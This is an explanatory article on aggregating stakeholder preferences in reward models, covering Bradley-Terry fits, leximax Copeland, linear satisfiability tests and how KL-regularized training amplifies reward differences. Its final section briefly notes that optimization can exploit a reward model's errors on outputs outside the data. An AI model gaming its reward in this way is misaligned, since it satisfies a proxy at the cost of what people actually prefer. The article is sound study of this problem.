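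Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) compare this to a limited budget in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. When stakeholders disagree about a pair, a large difference in reward raises the loss whichever output it favors, which keeps the weights small. Comparisons between very different outputs, or between outputs that differ in the same direction as many other pairs, then most influence how the fit uses this budget.

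The rewards of c and c′ differ by only about 0.001, so the error hardly matters for these two outputs. It matters more for outputs that were not in the data. An output with one unit less detail and one unit more sources than c would also get a lower reward than c, by about 0.12, although everyone would clearly prefer it.

### Leximax Copeland

Ge and colleagues show that fitting shared weights to majority labels restores pairwise majority consistency, but that every linear rule that uses only the winner of each comparison can still violate unanimity. Sometimes no set of weights agrees with all the majorities, so the rule has to reverse at least one. It treats a unanimous preference the same as a 51–50 majority, so it may reverse the unanimous one.

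Ge and colleagues therefore designed a rule called *leximax Copeland*. It builds a ranking from the top:

1. Among the outputs that some set of weights can rank first, it puts the one with the highest Copeland score in first place.
2. Keeping that choice fixed, it fills second place in the same way, and continues down the list.
3. Throughout, it considers only rankings that respect every unanimous preference.

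Such a ranking always exists under these assumptions, since each stakeholder's own ranking respects every unanimous preference and comes from some set of weights. The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. If more than half of the stakeholders rank the same output first, the rule ranks that output first. Moving the winning output up in a stakeholder's ranking never makes it lose.

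To fill each place in the ranking, the rule goes through the outputs one at a time, checking whether suitable weights exist. Each check is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. Twenty outputs need at most 210 checks, which is easy, but 2,000 outputs could need about two million. The developer also has to know which output the majority prefers in every pair and which preferences are unanimous. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both from samples, or fitting weights for each rater and using them to predict the rest of that rater's ranking. The guarantees cover only the outputs on the list, and many sets of weights can produce the same ranking but score new outputs differently.

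Leximax Copeland also keeps the main weakness of Copeland's rule. For the 101 stakeholders, it puts B first with any features that can represent everyone's ranking. This is because B has the highest Copeland score, and some weights put B first, since two of the stakeholders do. Pairwise majority consistency doesn't require A to be ranked above B here, because the majorities cycle.

Other voting rules are also hard to adapt. Kemeny's rule violates unanimity when it is restricted to rankings that a reward model's weights can produce. Adding unanimity as a condition makes the rule violate separability, a consistency requirement for merging groups of voters. Leximax Copeland also violates separability.

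### Do richer models or better data help?

Replacing weighted sums with more complex reward functions does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy show that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can still violate both requirements when stakeholders have linear preferences. They also prove that unanimity can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, within suitable limits on the parameters.

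For polynomials, the proof starts with a list of outputs on which one simple function gives every output the score it would ideally have if scores could be chosen freely. The list is long enough that no other polynomial of the allowed degree gives the same scores. The function decreases in a direction that all stakeholders like. Replacing one output with two that differ slightly in that direction barely changes the best fit, which therefore gives the lower score to the one that all stakeholders prefer. The construction uses 8 outputs for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

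Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the type of network used in language models, if the architecture is fixed. Even if it does, it relies on carefully arranged worst cases, which don't show how often a large reward model reverses a unanimous preference.

Changing the data is more promising. In each comparison, the difference between the two outputs' features has a direction and a length. If these differences cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, the linear fit respects every unanimous preference, including those about outputs that nobody has compared. This result requires at least two stakeholders with different preferences. Covering all directions evenly is not enough if the lengths vary with direction. A developer can equalize the lengths by rescaling the feature differences during training, but covering all directions evenly may require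 reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. This reweighting differs from the weighting against near-duplicates, which depends on how isolated each output is.

Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with such ideal data, and Hollender and Kraiczy question whether a reward model should satisfy it. If 51 per cent of people share one set of weights and 49 per cent share another, consistency requires the reward model to follow the larger group on every comparison. If two people in a hundred then switch to the smaller group, the model has to follow that group on every comparison instead. A fitted reward model moves gradually between the two, which can be an advantage for a developer who wants a compromise rather than a majority verdict.

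*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's loss beyond the unavoidable minimum into two parts. One part comes from features that treat different outputs as the same, and the other from preferences that no set of scores can match, such as cycles. Richer features shrink the first part but can increase the second, because the model then distinguishes outputs among which majority preferences cycle.

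Take the cycle of x, y and z in which every majority is two thirds. If the features cannot distinguish x from z, the model has to predict an even split between them. If the features can distinguish them, matching each majority would require a reward difference of log 2. These differences would add up to 3 log 2 around the cycle, but reward differences around a cycle always add up to zero. In both cases, the best fit gives all three outputs the same reward, so the total loss is the same.

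In experiments on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found that total loss was lowest with an intermediate number of features. Cycles alone cannot explain this, because a perfectly fitted model could leave the extra features unused and do no worse. Limited data or imperfect fitting probably contributed. Even so, the results suggest that a larger representation will not necessarily resolve disagreement between stakeholders.

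### When a linear reward can satisfy the requirements

Leximax Copeland assumes that some set of weights respects every unanimous preference, and it returns no ranking if none does. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop this assumption in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* and ask when a linear reward can satisfy the requirements.

Suppose a linear reward scores three outputs on a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them from highest to lowest value and a negative weight does the reverse, so no weight can put the middle output first, even if every stakeholder likes it best. With d features, and outputs whose feature vectors are in general position, a linear reward can produce every ranking of up to d + 1 outputs, but not every ranking of more than that.

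Nasipuri and colleagues also give an exact test for whether any weights satisfy every comparison that the reward has to respect. For each comparison, the test uses the preferred output's features minus those of the less preferred output. Suitable weights exist unless these differences, multiplied by non-negative numbers that are not all zero, can add up to zero. In the example with one feature, preferring the middle output to the first gives a difference of +1 and preferring it to the last gives −1. These add up to zero, so no weight can satisfy both preferences. In the earlier example with c and c′, the majority's own weights satisfy every comparison, so the failure comes from the Bradley-Terry loss and not from linear rewards.

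If no suitable weights exist, each output's reward can be corrected separately. If majority preferences form cycles, the method first drops enough of them to break the cycles, but never a unanimous one. A linear program then finds the smallest total correction that makes the reward respect all the remaining preferences. If there is a Condorcet winner, the corrected reward always ranks it first. The size of the correction depends on the minimum margin by which the program requires a preferred output to lead. For 20 outputs, the total correction is at most 100 times this margin, and some cases need at least 50 times.

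A new output has no correction, so in practice the developer can use only the weights. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second program that also penalizes comparisons the weights alone get wrong. They tested it on participants' rankings from the Habermas Machine. Each trial combined 500 questions with four statements each, and each of the 2,000 statements had 768 features. The table shows how often the weights reversed the required comparisons:

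| Method | All required comparisons | Unanimous | Other majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 17.5% | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| Smallest correction | 1.6% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| With a penalty for errors | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The new methods do much better, but the comparison favours them. They are designed to match the majorities that the test counts, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit also takes the minority's answers into account. The test also counts errors on the same comparisons used for fitting, so it doesn't measure how well the weights would rank new statements. Still, the results show that linear rewards can satisfy nearly all the requirements on real rankings, and that the usual loss leaves many unmet.

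### From a sound reward to an unsound policy

Even a reward model that orders every output correctly doesn't determine how often a language model gives each one. In the ideal case, training with the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model gives output x a probability proportional to

ref(x) × exp(β r(x)),

where ref(x) is its probability under the reference model and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Training therefore raises the probability of A relative to D if A has the higher reward, but A need not become the more likely output. With the fitted rewards for the 101 stakeholders and β = 5, A gains on D by a factor of about 9.5. If the reference model gave D 20 times as often as A, the trained model would still give D about twice as often.

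The same formula magnifies differences between labelling methods. If the reference model gives A and B equally often and β is again 5, the trained model gives A about 63 times as often as B with ordinary labels, but B about 95 times as often as A with majority labels.

It can also make a model give a modest majority's choice almost every time. Xiao and colleagues argue that if 60 per cent of people prefer x to y, a model choosing between them should give x 60 per cent of the time. The difference in reward is log 1.5, which produces this result when β = 1 and the reference model gives both equally often. But the model gives x 88 per cent of the time with β = 5, and 98 per cent with β = 10. Majority labels don't even contain the information needed to match the split, since they are the same whether 60 or 99 per cent of people prefer x.

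The comparisons used to fit a reward model can also become outdated during training. A Borda score is an average over the outputs that people compared. In the 21-stakeholder example, B scores higher than C because of the comparisons with D. If the language model stops producing D, a reward model fitted to the old comparisons will still score B above C.

Training also moves the language model towards outputs unlike any in the data, where the rewards are least reliable. Dong and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton that measured how far a reward model's scores diverge from the true reward as optimization against those scores becomes stronger. A guarantee about rankings on a fixed list of outputs offers little protection, because optimization can exploit the reward model's errors on outputs outside the list.

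Dong and colleagues show that the two sources of loss they identify also appear in direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. The method still assumes that a single score for each output can explain the comparisons, an assumption that Nash learning from human feedback doesn't make.
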